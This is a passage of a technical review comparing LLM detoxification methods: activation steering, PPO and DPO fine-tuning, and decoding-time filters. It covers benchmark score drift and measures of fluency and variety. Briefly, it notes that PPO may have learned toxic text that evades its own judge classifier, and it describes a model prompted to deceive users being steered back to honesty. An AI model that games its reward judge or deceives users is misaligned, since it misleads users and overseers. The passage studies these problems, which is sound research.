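Contrastive activation addition (CAA) on all layers scores very well on toxicity, but with DeepSeek it pushed perplexity above 1,000 and MMLU accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Random words are rarely toxic, so Rodríguez and colleagues do not count these results as valid. However, they ran CAA at a fixed strength of 1, so the results reflect a bad setting rather than the best CAA can do. The comparison in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) includes only settings that only slightly worsened perplexity and accuracy. There, CAA lowered the share of toxic outputs for Qwen 7B on TET to 14.2%, slightly below the 15.6% for LinEAS.

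On RTP, LinEAS and PPO were about equally good for the two smaller models. With 1,000 prompts, Gemma's 0.7% and 0.8% differ by only about one toxic text. The methods are easier to tell apart on TET, where PPO did better on all four models. It removed between 66% and 74% of toxic outputs, while LinEAS removed 70% for Gemma but only 35% to 45% for the others. Qwen 7B gave about 640 toxic replies to the 2,546 prompts without intervention, 390 with LinEAS and 170 with PPO. Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS as often on par with PPO, which fits the RTP results better than the TET results.

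PPO's lead is probably smaller than it looks, because PPO trained the model against the same classifier that measured the results. The model may have learned to write text that is toxic in ways the classifier misses, and the experiment had no second classifier to check this. PPO also gets more information from the same sentences, because the classifier scores new text that the model writes during training. LinEAS only matches activations on the examples and gets no feedback on what the steered model writes.

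More data helped PPO much more than LinEAS. With 1,024 sentences of each kind, PPO's toxic share on TET fell to 1.7% for Gemma, 2.0% for DeepSeek, 3.9% for Qwen 1.5B and 5.3% for Qwen 7B, compared with 3.5%, 9.5%, 12.6% and 13.9% for LinEAS. LinEAS also no longer beat simpler steering methods. ITI did better on Gemma, at 2.7%, and Linear-AcT did slightly better on the other three models, contrary to the claim in the paper's caption that LinEAS has a large advantage on TET.

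LinEAS still has the practical advantage of depending less on the choice of layers. Steering DeepSeek at its normalisation outputs instead of its attention outputs raised the toxic share on TET to 28.1% with ITI and 24.3% with Linear-AcT, well above the unmodified model's 18.6%. LinEAS lowered toxicity at both locations, reaching 8.5% at the attention outputs, though MMLU accuracy fell by two points there.

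A simple instruction to continue the text in a non-toxic way did little to reduce toxicity. For Qwen 7B, it lowered the share of toxic outputs on TET from 25.2% to 21.2% but raised it on RTP from 3.9% to 6.8%.

Adaptive steering may since have narrowed the gap with PPO. In the DSAS tests, gated LinEAS removed 84% of toxic TET outputs for Qwen 1.5B and 88% for Gemma, larger shares than PPO removed in the earlier experiment. For Qwen 7B it removed 56%, compared with PPO's 74%. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because even the unmodified Gemma had a toxic share of 18.5% in one and 13.4% in the other.

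### The GPT-2 Large table

Weng and colleagues compared their filter, TRACE, with ten other entries on 10,000 non-toxic RTP prompts, using 25 continuations per prompt. Yidou-Weng and colleagues later reprinted the table with a row for LTLA. The last column below gives each row's source.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability (%) | Perplexity | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
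| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 25.4 | 25.6 | apparently new in 2025 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8 | 32.6 | DExperts paper, 2021 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0 | 31.2 | DExperts paper, 2021 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7 | 60.0 | DExperts paper, 2021 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8 | 32.4 | DExperts paper, 2021 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 8.8 | 29.9 | MuCoLa paper, 2022 |
| FUDGE | 0.302 | 37.1 | 13.0 | MuCoLa paper, 2022 |
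| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4 | 14.3 | Quark paper, 2022 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5 | 12.5 | Quark paper, 2022 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6 | 21.6 | new in 2025 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6 | 27.5 | new in 2025 |
| TRACE, sharpened | 0.163 | 1.6 | 29.8 | new in 2025 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 1.5 | 29.8 | new in 2026 |

DAPT is further training on non-toxic web text. MuCoLa samples whole texts with the help of gradients.

PPLM and DAPT, both meant to reduce toxicity, score worse in the table than the unmodified model they started from, probably because the first row was scored differently. Weng and colleagues do not list the unmodified model among the results they copied, so they probably scored it themselves. Under the older scoring, the unmodified GPT-2 Large had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.53 and a toxicity probability of 52%. DAPT lowered that probability to 36%, while PPLM barely changed either figure. The newer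 scores from Ko and colleagues also show no benefit from PPLM.

The perplexities of PPO and Quark were also measured on a different scale. In the paper that supplied them, the unmodified model had a perplexity of 11.3, compared with 25.6 for Weng and colleagues. Quark raised perplexity by 10% and PPO by 26% from the 11.3 baseline, while TRACE raised it by 8% from its own. Weng and colleagues cross out the PPO and Quark values, arguing that perplexities so far below 25.6 often indicate repetitive text. That argument fits DPO better, because they ran it themselves and its perplexity fell below their baseline.

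FUDGE's row is also strange because its average of 0.302 is similar to those of DExperts and MuCoLa, yet its toxicity probability is three to four times as high. Both numbers can be right if FUDGE's worst texts are either very mild or very toxic, but a copying error or a different scorer is just as plausible.

### How Perspective's scores drifted

The unmodified model's score fell from 0.53 to 0.385 although its weights had not changed, probably because Perspective's scoring had changed. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective in February 2023 to rescore texts it had first scored before September 2020. The average score of the RTP prompts fell from 0.29 to 0.19. The number of sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228, and the least toxic quarter held 48,600 after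 rescoring.

The drift also affected a benchmark only about six months old. HELM, a public comparison of language models, had scored each model's texts with Perspective when it added the model. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, the share of texts rated toxic changed for 13 of them, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd least toxic.

The scores shifted by different amounts for different methods, which can change their ranking. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method published only a few months before the rescoring, fell from 0.332 to 0.236. Relative to the other methods, however, UDDIA now looked more toxic than when it was published, and DAPT looked less toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Perspective that would explain changes this large.

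Rescoring only the continuations creates another problem, because the prompts keep toxic or non-toxic labels based on their old scores. Suppose two prompts labelled toxic produce continuations that score 0.4 and 0.8, and one labelled non-toxic produces a continuation that scores 0.2. The group averages are 0.6 and 0.2. If the first prompt moves to the non-toxic group, the averages rise to 0.8 and 0.3, although no continuation has changed. Pozzobon and colleagues saw this effect in the original RTP results. Rescoring the continuations lowered measured toxicity, and rescoring the prompts as well raised it again, especially for toxic prompts.

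A rough correction for this could change the ranking in the GPT-2 Large table. The unmodified model's score fell to 73% of its old value, and UDDIA's to 71%. If the 2022 scores of Quark and PPO fell by as much, they would now be about 0.14 and 0.16, and Quark would have the lowest toxicity in the table, below LTLA's 0.152. Low scores may have fallen less than high ones, so this does not prove that Quark is better. But the table cannot support the claim that TRACE removes more toxicity than PPO or Quark.

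LTLA's small lead over TRACE is doubtful too. The LTLA paper's row for sharpened TRACE has exactly the same numbers as the TRACE paper's, so the LTLA paper seems to have copied them rather than scored TRACE again. TRACE's hidden Markov model (HMM) was also trained on texts that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, while LTLA's was trained on continuations of RTP training prompts. Part of LTLA's advantage may therefore come from more suitable training texts rather than its better use of context. The LTLA paper's introduction also says that "average toxicity" fell from 0.254 to 0.015, but these figures are toxicity probabilities.

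Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore old texts whenever they are available, and otherwise to treat the published scores as outdated. Once Perspective has closed, rescoring will require a different classifier.

### TRACE against DPO

The comparison of TRACE with DPO avoids most of these problems because Weng and colleagues ran both methods. On GPT-2 Large the two were practically tied, though the sharpened version of TRACE was ahead. On Gemma 2B, which they tested with 1,000 prompts, TRACE did better than DPO.

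| Gemma 2B | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability (%) | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.359 | 23 | 15.8 | 0.86 |
| DPO | 0.222 | 6 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| TRACE | 0.189 | 2 | 17.7 | 0.86 |

About 60 of the 1,000 prompts led the DPO model to produce at least one toxic text, compared with about 20 for TRACE. The two methods were almost equal when Weng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rate each set of 25 continuations from 1 to 5, with 5 for the least toxic. DPO scored 4.65 and TRACE 4.69, up from 4.39 for the unmodified model. GPT-4o mini also rated DPO's text as more fluent, at 3.94 against 3.72, so TRACE's advantage on Gemma is mainly in its Perspective toxicity scores and the variety of its text.

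TRACE's training may have been much more closely tied to Perspective, the test's judge, than DPO's was. Weng and colleagues had fitted TRACE's word weights to Perspective's scores of GPT-2 texts that continued RTP training prompts. For DPO they adapted the code of Lee and colleagues, whose original pairs started from Wikipedia sentences, with PPLM generating the toxic versions. If the new runs used similar pairs, DPO was trained on neither Perspective's scores nor the kind of prompt used in the test. In the LinEAS experiment, PPO was the method trained on the judge's scores, so in both cases the method with that advantage did better.

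DPO narrowed the model's output more than detoxification requires. Weng and colleagues measured the entropy of continuations, which is higher when the text is harder to predict. It was 52.1 for GPT-2 Large, 52.5 with TRACE and 39.5 with DPO. A perfect filter would remove only the toxic texts, which are a small part of the total on these prompts, so it could not cause a drop this large. Stopping DPO earlier might have preserved more variety but left more toxicity.

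Neither experiment covers steering, fine-tuning and filtering together. Rodríguez and colleagues tested no decoding-time filter. Weng and colleagues mention LiSeCo but did not run it, and the only activation method in their table is PPLM. PPO appears in both experiments, but it can't be used to compare methods across them, because one experiment used it to train a tiny adapter on 32 examples of each kind and the other used it to train GPT-2 on 85,000 prompts with a different reward. A fair test would fit all three kinds of method to the same labelled texts, score them with a judge that none of them had used, and compare them at equal losses in quality.

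### Cost by stage

Compute use is easier to compare than toxicity because it often differs between methods by a factor of ten or more. The times below come from different machines and models, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Data | Fitting | Added time per token | Extra memory in use | Access in use | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | 32 + 32 sentences | 16 seconds | negligible | 0.1 to 0.25 million numbers | activations | skip the maps |
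| LinEAS | 32 + 32 sentences | 564 seconds | negligible | 0.1 to 0.25 million numbers | activations | skip the maps |
| LiSeCo | 24,000 labelled comments | 2 minutes per layer | 8% to 17% | one vector per layer | activations | skip the shift |
| PPO with LoRA | 32 + 32 sentences, classifier | 5,940 seconds | none if merged | none if merged | weights | remove the adapter |
| Quark | 85,000 prompts, classifier | 100 GPU hours | almost none | none | weights | load the original model |
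| GeDi | labelled texts | 5 hours | 60% to 190% | a guide with 345 million parameters | token probabilities | skip the guide |
| TRACE | 10 million samples, scored texts | 20 hours per model, 10 seconds per attribute | 10% | about 223 million numbers for GPT-2 Large | token probabilities | skip the reweighting |

**Data and fitting.** ITI took 4 seconds to fit, less than Linear-AcT, while PPO took 5,940 seconds, about ten times as long as LinEAS. Shortening the training of LinEAS saves little in practice, because 100 steps instead of 1,000 left much of the toxicity in place. The PPO figure probably covers a single run, and the search for good settings, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, would multiply it.

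TRACE's 10 seconds of fitting require an existing HMM for the base model, and building one for GPT-2 Large took 20 hours, as long as 12 of the PPO runs. TRACE therefore saves no training time over a small adapter if a developer wants to control only toxicity. It can save time when there are many attributes to control, because each new one needs only new word weights. Two attributes can also share one filter if the program multiplies their weights. In a test that combined non-toxicity with political content, the toxicity probability was 2.7%, almost the same as with the toxicity filter alone, and the average political relevance score doubled from 0.17 to 0.34.

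Sampling texts from GPT-2 took 18 of the 20 hours, but a smaller sample might be enough. Reducing the number of samples from 10 million to one million raised TRACE's expected maximum toxicity on Gemma 2B from 0.189 to 0.195. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, sampling could take about two hours.

**Time during generation.** A LinEAS map can run at no extra cost if the software allows it to become part of the model. A normalisation layer multiplies its rescaled input $\hat{x}$ by learned constants $g$. Applying the map to the result gives

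$$\omega \odot (g \odot \hat{x}) + b = (\omega \odot g) \odot \hat{x} + b,$$

so a developer can store $\omega \odot g$ in place of $g$ and add $b$ as a bias. LiSeCo does not allow this, because its shift depends on the current activation.

Filters add time to every generation for as long as the model is in use. An overhead of 10% adds up to PPO's 5,940 seconds of training after 16.5 hours of generation, so a busy service makes up the time spent training an adapter within a day. Weng and colleagues measured TRACE's overhead while generating one text at a time, and it could differ in commercial services, which usually process many texts together. Older filters are far slower. Weng and colleagues quote 7.5 times the plain model's time for Mix and Match, which revises whole texts, and 15 to 20 times for MuCoLa.

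**Memory.** TRACE looks small because its classifier has only one weight per token, but the HMM is large. With 4,096 states and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its two main tables contain

$$4096^2 + 4096 \times 50{,}257 \approx 223 \text{ million}$$

numbers, more than a quarter of the 774 million in GPT-2 Large. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, which raises the total above one billion for a base model of roughly 2.5 billion parameters. The size depends on the number of states and the vocabulary and not on the size of the base model, so the relative burden would be much smaller for a large model.

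Training also needs memory. LinEAS has to store intermediate results from every layer for backpropagation. PPO normally needs a second copy of the model to compute the KL penalty, but with LoRA, the original model can be recovered by turning off the adapter. Rodríguez and colleagues did this, so they only had to add the classifier and a small component that estimates the expected reward.

A customer who receives only finished text from a hosted model can't use any of the methods in the table unless the provider offers fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the customer has to generate several texts and select one.

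Steering and filtering are the easiest to adjust. A provider can turn them off for one request, such as a moderator's request for examples of abuse, or change their strength without refitting anything. A separate LoRA adapter is almost as flexible, but once it is merged, the developer must subtract it or reload the original weights. After full fine-tuning, offering both versions means storing two complete models. Easy removal is a drawback when the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the steering maps or the filter, while undoing fine-tuning takes at least some work.

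## What each method does to fluency and variety

A method can remove a lot of toxicity with little compute and still make the text worse. Strong steering tends to make a model repeat itself. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies to the same prompt more alike, and reweighting during decoding can make the model choose words that fit badly. A quality score that detects one of these problems may miss the others, and perplexity, the most common score, sometimes improves as the text gets worse.

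### Loops, sameness and forced words

When Macocco and colleagues used Linear-AcT to steer SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, towards the concept "carrot", it wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Loops like this are typical of strong steering, because the shift favours the same words at every step and language models already tend to continue a repetition.

Xu and colleagues propose more generally that strong shifts push activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle. The formulas they derive from this assumption fit their measurements of lost coherence well. But the team did not locate the region, and other mechanisms could produce similar curves.

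Reinforcement learning usually leaves each reply fluent but makes replies less varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace this to the objective itself. Because the optimum multiplies each text's probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, a small difference in reward can become a large difference in probability. For example, a model might answer "Thank you" with five polite, harmless replies, each 20% of the time, and a classifier might score their toxicity at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. With a reward of 1 minus the score and $\beta = 0.005$, the optimal model gives the first reply 86% of the time.

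If the reward treated all five replies as equally good, they would stay equally common. GX-Chen and colleagues also see a drawback in this, because good answers that were rare before training remain rare compared with other good answers. For detoxification, this is an advantage, because the filtered distribution also keeps non-toxic texts in their original proportions.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports an example of this narrowing. A model built to solve database problems in five styles gave most of its answers in a single style after reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty. Reversing the direction of the KL term, as Quark does, preserved more of the styles, although GX-Chen and colleagues show that this does not guarantee variety.

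Supervised fine-tuning can reduce a chat model's variety more than reinforcement learning does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. In the chat version, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's variety, DPO another 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. In the reasoning version, supervised fine-tuning alone removed 62%, probably because its examples came from only two other models. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% on average. However, the reinforcement learning in the chat and reasoning versions rewarded verifiable answers, and rewarding a graded toxicity score may narrow the output more.

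Less variety can also come with better text. The fully trained Olmo models wrote stories that were much more alike than the base model's, but judges preferred them more than 97% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more varied than the texts they are meant to imitate, and that fine-tuning can correct this.

Reweighting can reduce fluency by forcing the model to use an unlikely word. Suppose a filter bans "jelly" and the text so far is "peanut butter and". If the model gave "jelly" a probability of 95% and "honey" 2%, "honey" may now be the most likely word. Its surprisal under the original model is $\ln(0.95/0.02) \approx 3.9$ nats higher than that of "jelly", which raises the perplexity of a 20-token text by 21%. The sentence still makes sense with "honey", but in other contexts every remaining word may fit poorly.

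The GPT-2 Large results that Yidou-Weng and colleagues reprinted fit this pattern. GeDi more than doubled perplexity but barely changed distinct-2, while DPO lowered both.

### Steering compared with prompting and supervised fine-tuning

Macocco and colleagues published the most systematic comparison of these trade-offs for steering in June 2026. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3 and of Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They ran every model unmodified and with each of five interventions: a written instruction, supervised fine-tuning with a small LoRA adapter, ITI, CAA and Linear-AcT.

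One task was to remove toxicity from replies to TET prompts. The steering methods learned from 356 very toxic and 379 harmless texts from RTP. For supervised fine-tuning, Macocco and colleagues chose 455 RTP texts in which a toxic opening has a harmless continuation, so that the model could learn to continue toxic text harmlessly. In the other task, concept injection, the models had to include one of 60 concepts, such as "carrot" or "sock", in their responses to general prompts such as "Tell a story".

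A larger model, OLMo 2 32B, rated the texts from 0 to 2. To check its ratings, Macocco and colleagues themselves rated 200 texts for toxicity and about 1,200 from the injection task for other qualities, without knowing which method had produced them. Their toxicity ratings matched the model's on 172 of the 200 texts and never differed by two points. The kappa coefficient, which measures agreement beyond chance up to a maximum of 1, was 0.86 for toxicity and 0.62 for fluency. It was only 0.46 for following instructions, mainly because the model gave the top rating to replies that merely elaborated on the instruction.

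All three steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting or supervised fine-tuning, often by a clear margin. A written instruction also did little to reduce toxicity in the LinEAS experiment. Many TET prompts strongly encourage abusive text, which may outweigh a general request to be polite. When the task was to inject a concept, however, prompting and supervised fine-tuning produced more relevant and more fluent text than steering.

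When steering successfully injected a concept, fluency usually fell, and the text often ignored the prompt. CAA had the best balance among the steering methods. These fluency scores come from the injection task because TET prompts already make a model's text monotonous and unnatural. The loss of fluency could be smaller in detoxification, since steering away from insults leaves a model many other things to write about, whereas steering towards "carrot" encourages it to repeat the word.

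The study did not test reinforcement learning or decoding-time filters. Supervised fine-tuning is a poor substitute for reinforcement learning here because it removes much less toxicity, while PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, did better than LinEAS on TET.

### Resistance in instruction-tuned models

Steering worked much less well on the instruction-tuned models. In the injection task, Macocco and colleagues could hardly distinguish the steered texts from unsteered ones. When asked to imagine a world, an instruction-tuned model described one without mentioning the carrot. Its fluency stayed close to the maximum, but mostly because steering had so little effect. Steering usually reduced toxicity in instruction-tuned models, but by less than in base models. It was also less effective on larger Qwen models. Macocco and colleagues think this may be because larger models have stronger tendencies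 that are harder to change.

This matters because most people use instruction-tuned models. But the study used only one setting for each combination of method and model, so shifts that were too small may partly explain the resistance. Macocco and colleagues recommend searching over settings for each new model and goal.

Searching for the best layers to steer can make a large difference. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B Instruct towards honesty after a system prompt had told it to deceive the user. They tried every layer, and at the best ones honesty scores rose to between 62 and 77 out of 100, while coherence stayed between 87 and 89. Steering also worked on the instruction-tuned Qwen3.6 27B.

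The goals also differ in how well they fit the model's training. An instruction-tuned model has already been trained to be honest and polite, so steering it toward those traits reinforces its training. Injecting an irrelevant concept, such as a carrot, works against its training to answer the question. This could explain why Macocco and colleagues found less resistance to detoxification than to injection.

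McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) reported a more visible form of resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic, and in 3.8% of cases it broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering continued. Smaller models did this less often. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same process could interfere with useful steering, but they did not test detoxification.

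Instruction tuning doesn't make every kind of steering harder. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), which examines how models choose between software tools, replacing activations changed the logits of instruction-tuned models more than those of base models.

### What perplexity misses

Macocco and colleagues used another model, OLMo 2 13B, to measure the perplexity of the generated texts. A text that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, lower than the 5.2 for a sensible statement about carrots and vitamin A. The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit scored 17.5. The short question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.3, although its grammar is perfect.

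Repetition lowers perplexity because each repeated word is easy to predict. Suppose a sentence of ten tokens has an average surprise of 3 nats per token, or a perplexity of 20. If the text repeats the sentence four more times and the scoring model gives every repeated token a probability of 95%, the average surprise falls to 0.64 nats and the perplexity to 1.9.

Fluent text can have high perplexity when the writing is original. Supervised fine-tuning raised perplexity by teaching the models a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences, but the text was still fluent. Across all the methods and models, the rank correlation between perplexity and the judge's fluency rating was 0.

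The type-token ratio did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Take these two texts of 20 words each:

- "A carrot is a carrot and a carrot is good. A carrot is a carrot and a carrot is good."
- "The carrot grew slowly in dark soil until a farmer pulled it up, washed off the mud and sliced it."

The first has five different words (a, carrot, is, and, good), so its ratio is 5/20 = 0.25. The second repeats only "the" and "it", so its ratio is 18/20 = 0.90.

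Both correlations come from the injection task and are calculated from 48 averages, one for each of the eight models in each of six conditions. They combine steering, which often produced loops, with supervised fine-tuning, which produced unusual but fluent text, so perplexity may still be useful for comparing different strengths of one method. The type-token ratio may have worked well partly because loops were the main failure in this task, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler damage.

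The ratio doesn't measure fluency, since shuffling the words of the second text produces nonsense but leaves the ratio at 0.90. Longer texts score lower because they reuse common words, so a comparison needs texts of similar length. The ratio also doesn't measure repetition across texts, so a model that answers every prompt with "Thank you" gets a perfect ratio of 1.

Measures of word variety across several texts can also miss similarity in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of wording in Olmo's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories had similar plots told in different words. Detecting this requires generating several replies to each prompt and measuring how similar their meanings are.

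Perplexity can also mislead when the altered model scores fixed texts, as in the Wikipedia tests of LinEAS. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can make a mistake even when its perplexity on the correct answer is close to the minimum of 1. The paper's example is copying a string of zeros and ones.

Suppose a model can copy some string of any length with near certainty. In a long enough string, changing one bit barely affects the model's output, because that bit is a tiny part of the input. The model therefore writes the original string instead of the changed one. It gets one bit wrong, but perplexity averages over all of them. If the string has 1,000 bits, the model gives the one correct bit it misses a probability of 0.1%, and it gives each of the others 99.9%, then

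$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(\frac{6.908 + 999 \times 0.001}{1000}\right) \approx 1.008.$$

The proof assumes that the model always chooses the most likely token and encodes word positions in one of the usual ways. Tests with Gemma 3 4B showed the predicted trend, but the results were very noisy. The averaging also affects ordinary text, since one absurd word in a long reply hardly changes its perplexity.

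A second result concerns confidence. Consider a model that chooses between two answers, is right with frequency $a$ and always gives its choice a probability of $1-\gamma$. Veličković and colleagues write its log-perplexity as

$$-a \ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma.$$

An intervention that only makes a model more or less confident can change its perplexity without changing which answers it ranks first, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time with 60% confidence has a perplexity of 1.81, while one that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence has a worse perplexity of 2.01.

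Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, then compared versions saved during training. On strings of the same lengths as in training, versions with lower perplexity tended to give better answers (a correlation of −0.94). On much longer strings the correlation was positive, and the version with the best answers had one of the highest perplexities. Perplexity may be similarly misleading for steered models, because steering can also produce activations unlike those in training.

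### Remedies for the damage from steering

A simple way to keep activations closer to normal is to preserve their norm, or length. After adding a shift $\alpha v$ to an activation $h$, the program rescales the result:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v, \qquad h' = \tilde h\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert \tilde h \rVert}.$$

If $h = (10, 0)$ and the shift is $(0, 10)$, the sum $(10, 10)$ has a length of 14.1. Rescaling it to the original length of 10 gives about $(7.1, 7.1)$. The activation now points 45 degrees away from its original direction, and its first coordinate has shrunk although the shift left it unchanged. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) therefore treats angle and length as separate settings. Choosing each token's shift to reach a fixed angle to the concept direction and then restoring the length produces exactly a rotation.

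Clamping limits the activation's position along the steering direction. With $v$ of length 1, the program computes $s = \tilde h \cdot v$ and replaces $\tilde h$ by

$$\tilde h + \big(\text{clamp}(s, \gamma_{\min}, \gamma_{\max}) - s\big)\, v,$$

where the clamp function moves $s$ to the nearest value within the allowed range. Suppose an activation has 5 units along a toxicity direction and the program subtracts 35. With a lower limit of 0 it ends at 0 instead of −30. LiSeCo similarly goes no further than its limit, but it computes the smallest sufficient shift directly instead of correcting an excessive one.

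Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested these two remedies together with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words already in the text. They steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity with directions from a sparse autoencoder. Using all three lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repeated three- and four-word sequences to about a third.

The experiment does not show which safeguard helped. A repetition penalty reduces repetition by design, even if the activations are as abnormal as before. Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that steering remained just as effective, but they compared only perplexity and repetition, not toxicity, with the safeguards on and off. Clamping can weaken the shift, so some of the improvement may have come with less detoxification. A better test would be to switch on one safeguard at a time and measure all three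 outcomes.

The main proposal in the paper is to steer only a random subset of tokens. For each token $t$, the program draws $m_t$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise (a Bernoulli variable), and adds

$$m_t\,\alpha v.$$

Randomly choosing which tokens to steer requires no probe or other model. Steering still has some effect on the other tokens, because attention carries information to them from the steered ones.

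Gemma's perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens, but steering about half of them gave most of the reduction in toxicity. On toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, steering 11% of tokens lowered Gemma's average toxicity probability by 0.12, steering 49% lowered it by 0.24, and steering 87% lowered it by 0.26. With Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved more than 95% of the effect of steering all of them.

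Steering a random half of the tokens at the same strength halves the total amount of steering, and simply making the shift weaker might work just as well. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered every token, the reduction in toxicity levelled off as strength increased, while perplexity and repetition rose sharply beyond a certain point. They chose a strength just below that point, where halving the total steering might weaken detoxification only slightly, however the steering is spread over the tokens. They also found that the best strength rises as fewer tokens are steered, and they describe strength and the share of tokens steered as largely interchangeable. A comparison between steering half the tokens at full strength and all tokens at half strength is missing.

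Steering the first 32 tokens in a randomly chosen 90% of texts affected 27% of all tokens and lowered Gemma's toxicity by 0.23. Steering a randomly chosen 29% of tokens lowered it by 0.19. At other settings, steering randomly chosen tokens did better, so it is still unclear which tokens are best to steer.

Correcting only the tokens that need it is a more targeted remedy. Herbster and colleagues project each activation onto the steering direction to get a position $\rho$, and leave it alone if $\rho$ is above a boundary $m$. Otherwise, their mirror method moves it by

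$$2\alpha(m - \rho)$$

along the direction, which for $\alpha = 1$ takes it equally far past the boundary on the other side. With a boundary of 0, a token at −1 moves to 1 and one at −0.1 moves to 0.1.

In conversations of 5 and 10 turns with Llama 3.3 70B, the mirror method and a fixed shift both restored honesty or compassion, but the mirror method caused the least repetition and the fixed shift the most. The fixed shift also lowered scores on general benchmarks, while the mirror method preserved them best. A third method, which moves every token below the boundary to the same target, harmed general ability when it steered Llama towards honesty. Many neutral tokens fell near or below the boundary, so this method shifted them unnecessarily. A toxicity probe that misjudges neutral text could cause the same problem.

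### Comparing methods across strengths

Almost every method has a setting that trades quality for lower toxicity. For steering it is the length of the shift, for GeDi the exponent, and for reinforcement learning $\beta$ or the number of training steps. If two methods are compared at only one setting each, either can look better, depending on the settings chosen. It is fairer to plot toxicity against quality over each method's whole range of settings.

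1. Choose several strengths for each method, including zero.
2. At each strength, generate the same number of continuations of the same prompts, with the same temperature and length limit.
3. Score the toxicity and quality of these texts with judges that none of the methods used in training.
4. Plot one point for each strength, connect the points of each method, and compare the curves at equal quality.

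For example, suppose method A leaves 8% of texts toxic at 95% of the original fluency and 3% at 80%, while method B leaves 6% toxic at 90%. The methods are nearly equal at 90% fluency, where a straight line between A's two points gives about 6.3% toxic. Comparing B only with A's stronger setting would make A seem better, because that setting leaves half as many toxic texts, but it also reduces fluency more. If the methods' curves of toxicity against fluency cross, the better method depends on how much fluency the user is willing to give up.

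A developer can also apply a method to a random half of requests. If the original model is toxic 20% of the time with a fluency of 1.8, and the steered model is toxic 2% of the time with a fluency of 1.0, this mixture is toxic 11% of the time with an average fluency of 1.4. Steering every request at medium strength is only worth using if it does better than the mixture. The straight line between the two models' scores is therefore a useful baseline for any measure that averages over texts. It does not apply to expected maximum toxicity or perplexity, which combine texts differently.

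Separate averages for toxicity and fluency may not show how many texts are both non-toxic and fluent. If 95% of texts are non-toxic and 60% are fluent, between 55% and 60% are both. Researchers who rate every text on both scales can report the exact share.

Some studies choose one point on the curve by a fixed rule. Herbster and colleagues use the setting with the strongest effect that keeps at least 90% of the original coherence. This rule is practical, but a 95% threshold might produce a different ranking. Researchers should also choose the setting on one set of prompts and report results on another, because the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is.

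Quality scores should cover ordinary prompts as well as toxic ones, since a deployed method affects both. To measure variety, a test should sample several continuations per prompt and compare only the non-toxic ones before and after the intervention. Karouzos and colleagues similarly compared only correct answers, because removing wrong answers also reduces variety. With that restriction, 83% of the loss in variety remained on one instruction-following benchmark and 38% on a programming benchmark.

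## Whether the reduction holds for other speakers, languages and judges

The probes, rewards and guides used in steering, fine-tuning and filtering almost all learn toxicity from labelled text, so any error in the labels passes into the controlled model. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, whose classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect called it offensive less often, so part of the error came from people misreading the dialect.

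### From a wrong label to an avoided dialect

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts in mainstream English and 1,000 in a dialect, and 100 in each group are toxic. A classifier catches 80% of the toxic texts from both, but it also flags 5% of the harmless mainstream texts and 20% of the harmless dialect texts.

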